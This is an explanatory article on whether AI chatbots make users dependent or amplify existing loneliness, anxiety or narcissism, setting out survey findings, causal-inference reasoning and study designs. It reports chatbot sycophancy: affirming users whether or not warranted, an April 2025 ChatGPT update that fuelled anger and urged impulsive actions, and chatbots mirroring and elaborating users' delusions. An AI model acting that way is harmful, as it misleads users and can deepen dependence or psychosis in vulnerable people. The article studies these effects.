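# Do AI chatbots create psychological dependence or amplify existing traits?

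## Personal use of chatbots and the dispute about its effects

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large collections of text to continue whatever a person types. Most people use them to look things up, write or do their jobs, but many also talk to them about their own lives, such as a quarrel with a partner, whether to leave a job, or an evening alone. People who do this a great deal tend to report more loneliness than others and more emotional dependence, which means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when it is unavailable. Some researchers have also linked heavy use to narcissism. Here narcissism means a personality trait that everyone has to some degree, involving self-importance, entitlement and a need for admiration, rather than the clinical disorder.

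The reason these things go together is disputed. Chatbots may change the people who use them, or people who were already lonely, anxious or hungry for admiration may use chatbots more.

### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Some companies sell relationships with chatbots. Replika, launched in 2017, lets each user design and name an avatar and decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. The app offers voice calls and draws on earlier conversations. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024. The company reported more than 40 million in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Character.AI users instead choose from characters made by other users, including romantic partners, fictional heroes, mentors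 and therapists, or create their own by specifying a name, a personality and rules of behaviour.

The companies behind general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude make no such promise and present them mainly as tools for information and work. In practice, the two kinds of product overlap a good deal. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 people who used ChatGPT and 101 who used Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 such users at length. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. Both groups liked the emotionally responsive, personal replies and having a listener who, unlike a friend, was always available and patient.

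People who use a companion app may not see companionship as their main reason for using it. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,131 American users of Character.AI for their main reason, and only 11.8% chose companionship. Yet when the same people described their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. Some of those conversations were role-play, in which affection is part of the story, so 92.9% is probably too high as a measure of attachment, just as 11.8% is probably too low.

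### How common personal use is

The most useful British figures come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Before enrolling participants in a trial, the researchers surveyed 2,028 adults, a census-representative sample. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI at least once for company, conversation or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use was on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which 68% had used, compared with 5% for products designed for companionship. Studies that recruit only Replika users therefore cover a small and perhaps unusual part of this behaviour. Younger people were more likely to have used AI in this way, and people who used AI heavily for any purpose were about eleven times as likely as others to have done so.

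The picture is similar among young people. Gallup, working with a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. Opinions of AI companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles who had one.

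US figures depend heavily on what the pollster counts. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, a survey for Elon University, Rainie and Husser (2026) screened 4,031 adult internet users in May 2026 and classed 27% as "AI companion users". This broad category includes anyone who uses a chatbot at least occasionally and had used one in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report of the same name (2026), 66% of these companion users gave entertainment as a purpose, 38% personal advice, 32% talking about their feelings and 20% company when lonely. The group who used AI for company when lonely, arguably closer to what most people understand by companion users, is a little over 5% of American adults online. The products were again mostly general ones, with 83% having used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. Asked how they would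 feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

Other surveys of similar people also produced very different results, mainly because they asked different questions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. Among American teenagers, the figures range from 13% who used generative AI for emotional support to 52% who regularly used it for companionship.

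Personal use looks much rarer when studies count conversations instead of people. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic ran an automated classifier over a random sample of a million conversations with its assistant Claude and found that roughly 6% were requests for guidance on what to do in the user's own life. In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab analyzed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority. These results do not contradict the surveys, which count someone as a user if they asked ChatGPT for comfort once in a year, even if all their other conversations were about spreadsheets. But emotional use was concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of the voice mode, so in the research that follows, an average over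 all users can hide a large effect on a few.

### Why chatbots tend to flatter

Much of the worry concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views, actions or self-image whether or not this is warranted. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot that, given only the user's side of the story, says their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, nor is sympathizing with one who has reason to be upset.

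The usual explanation starts with how developers train these systems. After its first training on text, a language model converses poorly, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more of what people chose. People like to hear that they are right, so their choices can favor answers that agree with them. The ratings also cover short exchanges, whereas users may come back for months. Kirk and colleagues argue that a model that learns to please in a brief exchange may behave in ways that serve people badly over a long one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions"; the company began withdrawing it after three days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down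 clicks, which weakened the main signal that guided training, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

The explanation is probably right in part, but recent measurements complicate it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one, using three large collections of human preferences. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user had a valid point. But when users made mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, voters on one open website still favoured the more agreeable answer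 by 23.4 points, while raters in the most carefully balanced collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Sycophancy does not come only from training on human ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from before and after this preference training, on multiple-choice questions. Every model already shifted towards an answer the user suggested before any preference training. Early versions largely did not give up a stated answer when the user objected, but every version that had gone through the later stages of training did. Sycophancy may also be worse in products that remember their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

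### Two popular positions

One view is that chatbots make people needy or self-absorbed. Kirk and colleagues come close to the first claim when they suggest that AI built for immediate appeal may create "self-reinforcing cycles of demand", in which people want more of something that resembles a relationship but doesn't nourish them as a relationship normally does. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern that time and emotion spent on a chatbot may displace other people and leave the user with unrealistic expectations of intimacy. The claim that chatbots make people self-absorbed rests more on flattery. Friends contradict us, get bored and want to talk about themselves, and someone who spends enough hours with a chatbot that does none of this might come to expect the same deference from everyone.

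The Next Web's *Narcissism, Machiavellianism, and the people who lean hardest on AI* takes the opposing view that chatbots do less to give people new problems than to "feed the ones we already have". It cites the psychologist Kağan Kırcaburun, who found that people with higher narcissism scores also reported more problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with daily life. It also cites the psychiatrists Ashleigh Golden and Elias Aboujaoude, who describe how chatbots can reinforce the cycles behind anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. An anxious person asks for reassurance, feels relief, and so learns to ask again. This can go further with a chatbot because it doesn't lose patience, as a parent or friend eventually does.

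Zhang and colleagues describe a more benign explanation, the "social compensation" hypothesis, in which people with few human ties turn to chatbots to meet needs that nobody else is meeting. If this fully explains the link between loneliness and heavy use, that link is little evidence that chatbots are harmful.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Golden and Aboujaoude's anxious patient was anxious before using a chatbot and, if they are right, is worse off for its reassurance. The Next Web's essay itself ends with the question of whether a chatbot's unlimited flattery leaves a narcissist unchanged or "slowly turns the dial up", which it says research has yet to answer.

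### Terms used in the research

Psychologists distinguish traits, which are lasting dispositions such as narcissism, from states, which are passing conditions such as feeling lonely tonight. An experience can easily change a state without changing a trait. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI. This result describes their states and doesn't show whether they become happier people.

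A correlation is a tendency of two measurements to rise and fall together. Its usual measure, r, ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no such tendency. Gallup found a correlation among young people, with those who used AI as a friend also reporting more loneliness. Its researchers pointed out that the loneliness might have led to the AI use, the AI use might have affected the young people's social lives, or other circumstances might explain both.

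A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide who talks to a chatbot. The two groups will then be about equally lonely at the start, apart from chance differences, so a reliable difference at the end must come from the chatbot. The people who do not get the treatment under test form the control group, and what the trial can show depends on what they do instead. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Comparing those versions tests the effect of the chatbot's manner, but it cannot show what would have happened to the same people with no chatbot. Some findings from a randomised trial are still only correlations. In a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, longer daily use went with worse outcomes, but the researchers warned against reading this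 as cause and effect.

To express the size of a difference, researchers often use the effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose loneliness is scored from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the chatbot group ends with an average score of 44 and the control group with 40. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so d = 4/20 = 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the chatbot group is lonelier than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rough convention, treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Researchers often report a 95% confidence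 interval with d, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results. Without preregistration, a team can measure many outcomes and report only those that showed an effect. With 20 unrelated outcomes and the customary 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Kirk and colleagues preregistered their trial, as did OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, so readers can check which findings came from planned analyses.

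## Selection, creation and amplification as three different claims

If a chatbot made someone lonelier, that person is lonelier than they would have been over the same months without it. Statisticians call the results with and without the chatbot potential outcomes, and researchers can observe only one of them for each person. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) introduces the idea with two invented patients. Zeus dies five days after a heart transplant but would have lived without it. Hera has the same operation and survives, but she would have survived without it too. The transplant therefore affected Zeus's survival but not Hera's.

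For a chatbot user, let Y(1) be the person's loneliness score after a year of heavy use, Y(0) the score the same person would have after a year without it, and T the score at the start. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). No study can calculate it for an individual, because one of the two scores is always missing, but a good study can estimate its average over a group. The claims in this dispute differ mainly in how that average depends on where people started:

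effect(t) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people whose starting score T was t

Selection means that people with a higher starting trait T are more likely to become heavy users, but use doesn't change the outcome for any of them, so Y(1) = Y(0). Creation means that chatbot use raises a tendency by the same amount at every starting level, so effect(t) is positive and constant. Amplification means that use raises the tendency more in people who already had more of it, so effect(t) grows with t. The starting trait is then a moderator, a characteristic measured before exposure that changes the size of the effect.

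A moderator need not cause the difference it marks. In *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, Bulbulia (2024) gives the example of asking whether a year of weekly religious services affects people born in Australia and people born in Egypt differently. We can ask this without imagining a change to anyone's birthplace. Likewise, lonely people might react more strongly to a chatbot because they use it late at night and lose sleep. In that case, better sleep might protect them even if they stayed lonely.

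Y(0), the outcome without a chatbot, depends on what people do instead, just as a control group's result does in a trial. Treatments raise a similar problem. In Hernán and Robins's example, a patient named Zeus dies after a transplant but might have survived with a better surgeon, so "the effect of a transplant" has no definite value until someone specifies the operation. Likewise, a warm companion app and a curt assistant are different treatments.

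### One gap with three possible histories

Suppose 1,000 people have never used a chatbot. On a loneliness scale from 0 to 10, 500 of them score 2 and 500 score 6. A year later, 400 of them are heavy users and 600 are light users. In a survey, the heavy users score 1.67 points higher on average than the light users. At least three histories could explain this difference.

In the selection history, 20% of the low scorers and 60% of the high scorers take up heavy use, which doesn't change their scores. The heavy users are then 100 people who score 2 and 300 who score 6, with an average of 5. The light users are 400 people who score 2 and 200 who score 6, with an average of 3.33.

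In the creation history, 40% of each group take up heavy use, and each of them gains 1.67 points. This raises the heavy users' average from 4 to 5.67, while the light users' average stays at 4. In the amplification history, 40% of each group also take up heavy use, but it adds nothing to the low scorers' scores and 3.33 points to the high scorers', who move from 6 to 9.33. The heavy users again average 5.67 and the light users 4.

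| | Selection | Creation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between heavy and light users in the survey | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Average effect in a trial | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Effect on low scorers | 0 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Effect on high scorers | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Standard deviation among the treated in a trial | 2 | 2 | 3.67 |

The gap in the survey is always the sum of two parts:

gap = average effect on the heavy users + gap that would have existed without any chatbots

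The sum is 0 + 1.67 under selection and 1.67 + 0 under creation and amplification. A randomised trial would remove the second term, so it would find no effect under selection and an average effect of 1.67 under both creation and amplification. Researchers can therefore use the average effect to rule out pure selection, but not to distinguish creation from amplification. To do that, they have to compare the effect on people who started low with the effect on people who started high. The difference is 0 under creation and 3.33 under amplification.

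The spread of scores is a further clue. Without chatbots the standard deviation is 2. If use adds the same amount to everyone, the treated group moves up the scale without spreading out. Under amplification half of the treated group sit at 2 and half at 9.33, which gives a standard deviation of 3.67. (This also affects d. Researchers who pool the two groups' standard deviations would report 0.83 under creation and about 0.56 under amplification for the same 1.67 points.)

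A wider spread shows that the effect varied between people, but not that it followed the trait. If use added 3.33 points to a random half of each group, the standard deviation would rise to 2.60 without any amplification. Nor does an unchanged spread show that the effect was the same for everyone. Hernán and Robins imagine 20 relatives of Zeus, among whom a transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant and ten if nobody did, so the average and the spread would stay the same even though the transplant changed the outcome for twelve people. They point out that a trial can measure the difference between the two groups' spreads but not the spread of the individual effects, because nobody is in both groups.

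### People who use more and also react more

*The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2013) suggests that real populations contain a mix of these histories. Valkenburg and Peter wanted to explain why thousands of studies of television, games and other media had mostly found small average effects. Two reviews of violent video games, for instance, found correlations with aggression of 0.08 and 0.19. They proposed that effects depend on a person's disposition, stage of development and social surroundings, all of which researchers can assess before the person uses the medium. In their model, these characteristics predict who uses a medium and also change how strongly the user responds to it in thought, feeling and bodily arousal. The resulting effects can then alter later use and even the characteristics themselves. When Valkenburg and Peter reviewed the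 research on dispositions, they found strong evidence that dispositions predict media use and "less strong, but not absent" evidence that they change how strongly users respond.

They also suggest why one disposition might play both roles. People seek out material that fits what they already think and feel. They also process it more easily, which is pleasant and frees up attention, so it may affect them more. A television programme fits only some of its viewers, whereas a chatbot that agrees with its users gives each of them material that fits. If the hypothesis is right, chatbots should therefore be an unusually good test of it.

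The arithmetic changes when both roles operate. If 20% of the low scorers and 60% of the high scorers become heavy users, and heavy use adds nothing to the low scorers' scores but 3.33 points to the high scorers', then heavy users average 7.5 and light users 3.33. Of this 4.17-point gap, 1.67 would have existed without chatbots and 2.5 is the effect on the heavy users. A trial on the whole population would find an average effect of only 1.67, because it would give the chatbot to many low scorers who would not have chosen to use it heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises this combination as a concern about people with mental health problems, who may both use AI more heavily and be more likely to have their symptoms amplified.

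Evidence about who uses chatbots can be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to say they used it for companionship, and interpreted this as support for social compensation. This is plausibly selection, but some users' networks may have shrunk after they started using the chatbot.

### Thresholds and spirals

Some harms are more nearly present or absent than a matter of degree. Triggering means that chatbot use brings on a condition only in people whose vulnerability exceeds some threshold. The idea comes from diathesis-stress theories of mental illness ("diathesis" means predisposition). *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies Zubin and Spring's 1977 version, in which psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, emerges when stress exceeds a vulnerable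 person's capacity to adapt. Long, emotionally charged conversations with a chatbot, available at any hour, may be one such stress.

Suppose people fall ill whenever their vulnerability and stress add up to more than 10. Ordinary life supplies 2 units of stress, and heavy chatbot use adds 1. People with a vulnerability above 8 therefore fall ill without chatbots, and heavy use lowers that threshold to 7. The chatbot makes the difference only for people between 7 and 8. So even when a predisposed person used a chatbot heavily and then became psychotic, the chatbot may not have been the cause, because the person might have fallen ill anyway. Trials are also poor at finding such effects. If one person in a thousand is between 7 and 8, a trial that gives chatbots to 500 people has only about a 39% chance of including one.

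Stress and vulnerability are hard to separate in practice. In *Diathesis-stress theories in the context of life stress research*, Monroe and Simons (1991) warned that researchers usually ignore how a predisposition shapes a person's life, which biases their measurements of stress. Someone developing psychosis may sleep badly, quarrel with relatives and talk to a chatbot until morning, in which case the heavy use is partly an early sign of the illness.

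In a reinforcing spiral, a trait leads to use, use strengthens the trait, and the stronger trait leads to more use over time. Slater, Henry and colleagues (2003) proposed an early version for teenagers and violent films, games and websites in *Violent Media Content and Aggressiveness in Adolescents*. They argued that violent media making young people aggressive and aggressive young people choosing violent media are "not competing explanations", although researchers had tended to ask which was true. They also suggested that teenagers drawn to violent media by their own aggressiveness might be especially vulnerable to its effects.

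A two-year study surveyed 2,550 pupils from 20 American middle schools up to four times. Violent media use was associated with aggressiveness in the same survey and also predicted it in the next one. In the other direction, aggressiveness was linked to violent media use only within the same survey, so the evidence that aggressiveness leads to later use was weaker.

A spiral, in which loneliness increases chatbot use and use increases loneliness, can look like amplification even when everyone is equally susceptible. Suppose two people have loneliness scores of 2 and 6. Each week they use a chatbot for as many hours as their current score, and every hour adds 0.05 points. After ten weeks they score about 3.3 and 9.8, and the gap between them has grown from 4 points to 6.5 because the lonelier person used the chatbot for more hours. If a trial held both of them to four hours a week, each would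 gain 2 points, the gap would stay the same, and researchers would not detect the spiral. To detect it, they have to follow people who choose their own hours.

Psychiatrists have proposed a similar loop for delusions. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes an "amplification spiral" in which a chatbot mirrors the user's wording, elaborates the user's ideas and agrees with them. There is separate evidence for each of these behaviors, but Augustin and colleagues stress that their combined role in producing or sustaining delusions is a hypothesis. They apply the term both to people already vulnerable to psychosis and to previously healthy people, so it covers not only amplification but also triggering and perhaps creation, as defined above.

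### Cases that blur the definitions

Amplification is easy to claim after the fact. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who had intimate relationships with chatbots, and concluded that a chatbot intensifies whatever psychological course the user is already on. One woman said that she had become more selfish and calculating, and that her partner, friends and therapist had noticed a change for the worse. Pang and colleagues attribute such outcomes to existing patterns like avoidance, narcissism or poor self-regulation. But they met their interviewees when the relationships were already under way, and nothing the woman told them shows that she was selfish beforehand, so her account fits creation as well as it fits amplification.

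The positive accounts fit amplification even less. One participant had tested as anxiously attached before she started using her chatbot and felt that her attachment style had since become much healthier. Another used to be irritable at work and had learned to stay calm. In both cases the earlier trait got weaker. Pang and colleagues still class these as positive amplification, and describe the confidence that some users gained as a capacity they already had. If any change, good or bad, can be explained by a hidden trait, no result could count against the theory.

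The remedy is to name the disposition in advance and measure it before anyone uses the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They predicted that those who were lonelier at the start would increasingly see the chatbot as humanlike, which the results could have contradicted. Measuring the trait afterwards is a poor substitute because chatbot use may have changed it. Bulbulia shows that sorting people by something the exposure has altered can bias the estimate of the exposure's effect.

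Even medical records can leave it unclear whether symptoms or chatbot use came first. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Yet 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, so at least seven of the 18 amplification cases were first episodes. Symptoms may well begin before a patient first sees a psychiatrist, and most of the 28 had a history of other treatment. But nobody has validated these ratings clinically, and the distinction between amplifying an illness and triggering one depends on what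 clinicians happened to write down.

Researchers who measure a trait beforehand can also capture a passing state instead. Suppose people tend to download a companion app in the worst week after a breakup, when they score 6 for loneliness instead of their usual 4. Most will drift back towards 4 with or without the app, so researchers without a control group would wrongly attribute the improvement to the app. A randomised trial avoids that mistake because its control group drifts back too, but researchers could still misidentify the moderator. If the app affects people who score 6 more strongly, the vulnerable group may be people having a bad month, which nearly everyone has at some point. Valkenburg and Peter count both moods and personality as dispositions, and concede that the line between lasting and passing ones is often unclear. Measuring people several times before the trial begins would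 help to separate them.

Whether an effect is uniform also depends on whether it is measured in points or percentages. In the creation history, everyone gains 1.67 points, which is an 83% increase for someone who started at 2 and a 28% increase for someone who started at 6, so the percentage increase is largest for the least lonely. If use instead raised every score by half, low scorers would go from 2 to 3 and high scorers from 6 to 9. That effect would be uniform in percentages but would count as amplification in points.

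When both the exposure and the moderator cause the outcome, the exposure's effect must vary with the moderator on the absolute scale, the relative scale or both, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. A claim of amplification therefore has to specify its scale. Percentage changes mean little for questionnaire scores, because the zero point is arbitrary. For illnesses, the difference in risk is usually the more useful measure. If chatbots raised the yearly risk of some illness from 1% to 2% in most users and from 10% to 15% in predisposed ones, the risk would double in the first group and rise by only half in the second. But there would be one extra case per hundred users in the first group and five in the second.

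The limits of a questionnaire's scale can also bias the results. Someone who starts at 9 on a ten-point loneliness scale can gain only one more point, however much lonelier they become. A uniform effect then looks smaller in the most predisposed people, and real amplification may not show up. At the bottom of a scale, the bias can go the other way. The pupils in Slater's study averaged between 1.37 and 1.53 on an aggressiveness scale from 1 to 4, so many of them were close to the minimum. A questionnaire may miss small changes there among the least aggressive pupils and make the effect look concentrated in the others.

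### Whether amplification excuses the product

Pang and colleagues write, "The technology is agnostic; it magnifies the signal it receives." The same kind of system helped some of their interviewees and isolated others, so they conclude that the user's emotional course and capacity for self-reflection decided the outcome. They still want designers to build in gentle disagreement, and they say platforms have a responsibility not to capriciously break bonds they have allowed users to form. A company could easily go further than Pang and colleagues and use their conclusion as a defence, arguing that it gave everyone the same chatbot and most of them were fine.

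The defence confuses two comparisons. Differences in disposition may explain why one user fared worse than another, but they don't explain why that user fared worse than she would have without the chatbot. In the amplification history, a high scorer ends at 9.33 and would otherwise have stayed at 6. Those 3.33 points are as much an effect of the chatbot as the 1.67 points in the creation history. In the same way, the transplant killed Zeus even though Hera survived hers. Only pure selection would excuse the company, because only then is Y(1) equal to Y(0) for everyone.

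A chatbot's developer also decides how readily it agrees and how warmly it talks, and can compare different versions on similarly predisposed users. If a blunter version left the high scorers at 7 instead of 9.33, most of the harm would be due to the design. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update, it changed the product without changing its users' dispositions.

A company can cause a harm without being to blame for it, and whether its chatbot amplified an existing trait affects how much blame it deserves. It seems unfair to hold a company responsible for harm that arises from a rare vulnerability it could not have known about. Some users may benefit from the same behaviour that harms others, and a restriction that protects one user in a hundred burdens the other ninety-nine. When a chatbot triggers an illness, the next ordinary stress might have brought it on anyway.

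As evidence accumulates, it becomes harder for a company to plead ignorance. Once it knows that lonely users react badly, it can no longer defend itself by saying that other users are fine, because it knows whom it needs to protect. Lonely users may also be many of its heaviest users. In the example where high scorers both used the chatbot more and reacted more, they were half of the population and three quarters of the heavy users.

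## Study designs that can tell the three apart

Several designs can estimate the average effect of chatbot use reasonably well, which is enough to rule out pure selection. A test of amplification has to compare the effects on low and high scorers, which is much harder, mainly because it takes so many participants.

### Surveys taken once

A one-off survey is the weakest design for this purpose. Researchers can adjust the results by comparing heavy and light users who are alike in age, sex, education and so on, but that removes selection only on the characteristics they measured. They also have to pick characteristics that chatbot use can't have changed. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe a survey of French adults that adjusts for how many friends people had at the age of fifteen, which for most of them was long before modern chatbots. Adjusting for how many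 friends they have now would be a mistake, because if chatbot use makes people lose friends, the adjustment would hide part of the harm.

### Following the same people over time

In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly to see whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first. The usual analysis is the cross-lagged panel model, which has two equations:

use(t) = a₁ + b₁ × use(t−1) + c₁ × loneliness(t−1) + error

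loneliness(t) = a₂ + b₂ × loneliness(t−1) + c₂ × use(t−1) + error

Here t is the current survey and t−1 the one before. The b terms measure how much each score carries over from one survey to the next. If c₁ is positive, lonelier people later use chatbots more than less lonely people whose earlier use was the same, which looks like selection. If c₂ is positive, heavier users are later lonelier than lighter users who were equally lonely before, which looks like an effect of the chatbot. If both are positive, the pattern looks like a reinforcing spiral.

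A single survey is an imperfect measure of how lonely someone usually is. Suppose two people both score 5 on loneliness today, but one usually scores 7 and is having a good week, while the other usually scores 3 and is having a bad one. If chronically lonely people tend to use chatbots more, the heavier user is probably the one who usually scores 7, and will probably score higher next time even if the chatbot had no effect.

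This bias can be large. Suppose use and loneliness don't affect each other at all. A share s of the variance in each comes from stable differences between people, the stable parts correlate at ρ, and the rest is random fluctuation. With all scores in standard deviations, researchers would still find

c₂ = ρs(1 − s) / (1 − ρ²s²)

With s = 0.75 and ρ = 0.5, c₂ is about 0.11. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (Marttila, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a convention under which 0.07 is a medium effect in such models and 0.12 a large one. The two equations are symmetrical, so c₁ would also be about 0.11, and researchers would mistake a stable correlation for a reinforcing spiral.

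*The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* found a similar result with real data. It applied the model to pairs of variables picked at random from a large panel study, requiring only that the two correlate at between 0.20 and 0.70. The model produced significant "causal" effects in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research.

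*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* proposes adding a random intercept, which represents each person's usual level:

loneliness(t) = group average(t) + person's usual difference from it + deviation(t)

Researchers split use in the same way and apply the two cross-lagged equations only to the deviations. c₂ then measures whether people who used a chatbot more than they usually do were later lonelier than they usually are. Fixed-effects models also compare people with themselves, but unlike the random-intercept model, they don't assume that a person's usual level is unrelated to the deviations.

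The correction can change the conclusion. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) applied both versions to six surveys of 4,671 American adolescents about how much smoking they saw in films and how much they smoked. The two models' cross-lagged effects differed in size, statistical significance and even sign. However, the random-intercept model needs at least three surveys, and an earlier review that Usami cites found that 39% of 270 such studies had only two.

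*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of the longest studies of companion users, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained use to lower well-being. Earlier use had no significant direct link with later well-being. It predicted later use, and people with higher later use reported lower well-being in the same second survey. The link between later use and well-being, an important step in the argument, is therefore still a correlation at one point in time.

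The study by Marttila and colleagues is closer to what chatbot research needs. They surveyed 753 Finnish adults about loneliness and problematic internet use every six months for three years. Stable differences between people accounted for 76.5% of the variation in loneliness and 78.9% in problematic use. When people's use was more problematic than usual for them, they tended to be lonelier than usual in the same survey. But neither predicted the other six or twelve months later.

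That result has at least three explanations. Use and loneliness may affect each other within weeks, too fast for surveys six months apart to detect. Marttila and colleagues compare this to testing aspirin, which does nothing in the first few minutes, a lot after a few hours and little the next day. A divorce or a lost job might also raise both use and loneliness at once. Random intercepts and fixed effects remove only differences between people that stay constant, so they can't account for events like these. They also treat any lasting harm that a chatbot did before the first survey as part of the person's usual level.

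Some methodologists therefore oppose requiring random intercepts. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* argues that adjusting for characteristics researchers have measured is often reasonable. That may be true where researchers know what drives the behaviour and have measured it well. In chatbot research, the obvious candidates are lasting loneliness and personality, which are the kind of stable differences that produce false effects in models without random intercepts.

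Even a good panel model estimates an average across people, so to test amplification, researchers have to check whether c₂ is larger among those who were already high in the trait. The choice of questionnaire can matter as much as the choice of model. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long panel study, found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness when it was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, but not when it was measured with a broader scale of social connection.

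### Matched users, bans and outages

Researchers can also match people who start using a chatbot with similar people who don't, and compare how much each group changes:

effect = (users' score after − before) − (non-users' score after − before)

Comparing users with non-users works if the two groups would have changed equally without the chatbot. Matching them on a single starting score doesn't guarantee that. For example, researchers might match a woman who downloads an app just after a breakup to a non-user who is always that lonely. Her recovery from the breakup will then look like an effect of the app. Several earlier scores for each person would expose the problem.

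Bans can avoid selection because a government or company takes chatbots away from people regardless of their traits. The best-known case is Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also used tools to get around the ban, so not everyone in Italy lost access to a chatbot. Research on the ban has focused on programmers' work, and nobody appears to have published a study of its effect on loneliness or dependence.

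Character.AI's age limit might be more useful. The company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 (Nolan, 2025). Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after that date, since the two groups are nearly the same age and only one lost access. Some 17-year-olds will have lied about their age or moved to ChatGPT, which would make the effect look smaller. As with the Italian ban, there seems to be no published study of what happened to the users.

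An outage is too short to change a trait, but it could be a good test of emotional dependence, which by definition involves distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Testing amplification with either a ban or an outage requires trait scores from before the event. Because these events often come with little or no warning, researchers already running a panel study would be best placed to use them.

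### Trials that assign people to use a chatbot

In one of the largest randomised trials on this subject, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The trial involved 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Loneliness rose in the chatbot group relative to the control group, which selection alone can't explain.

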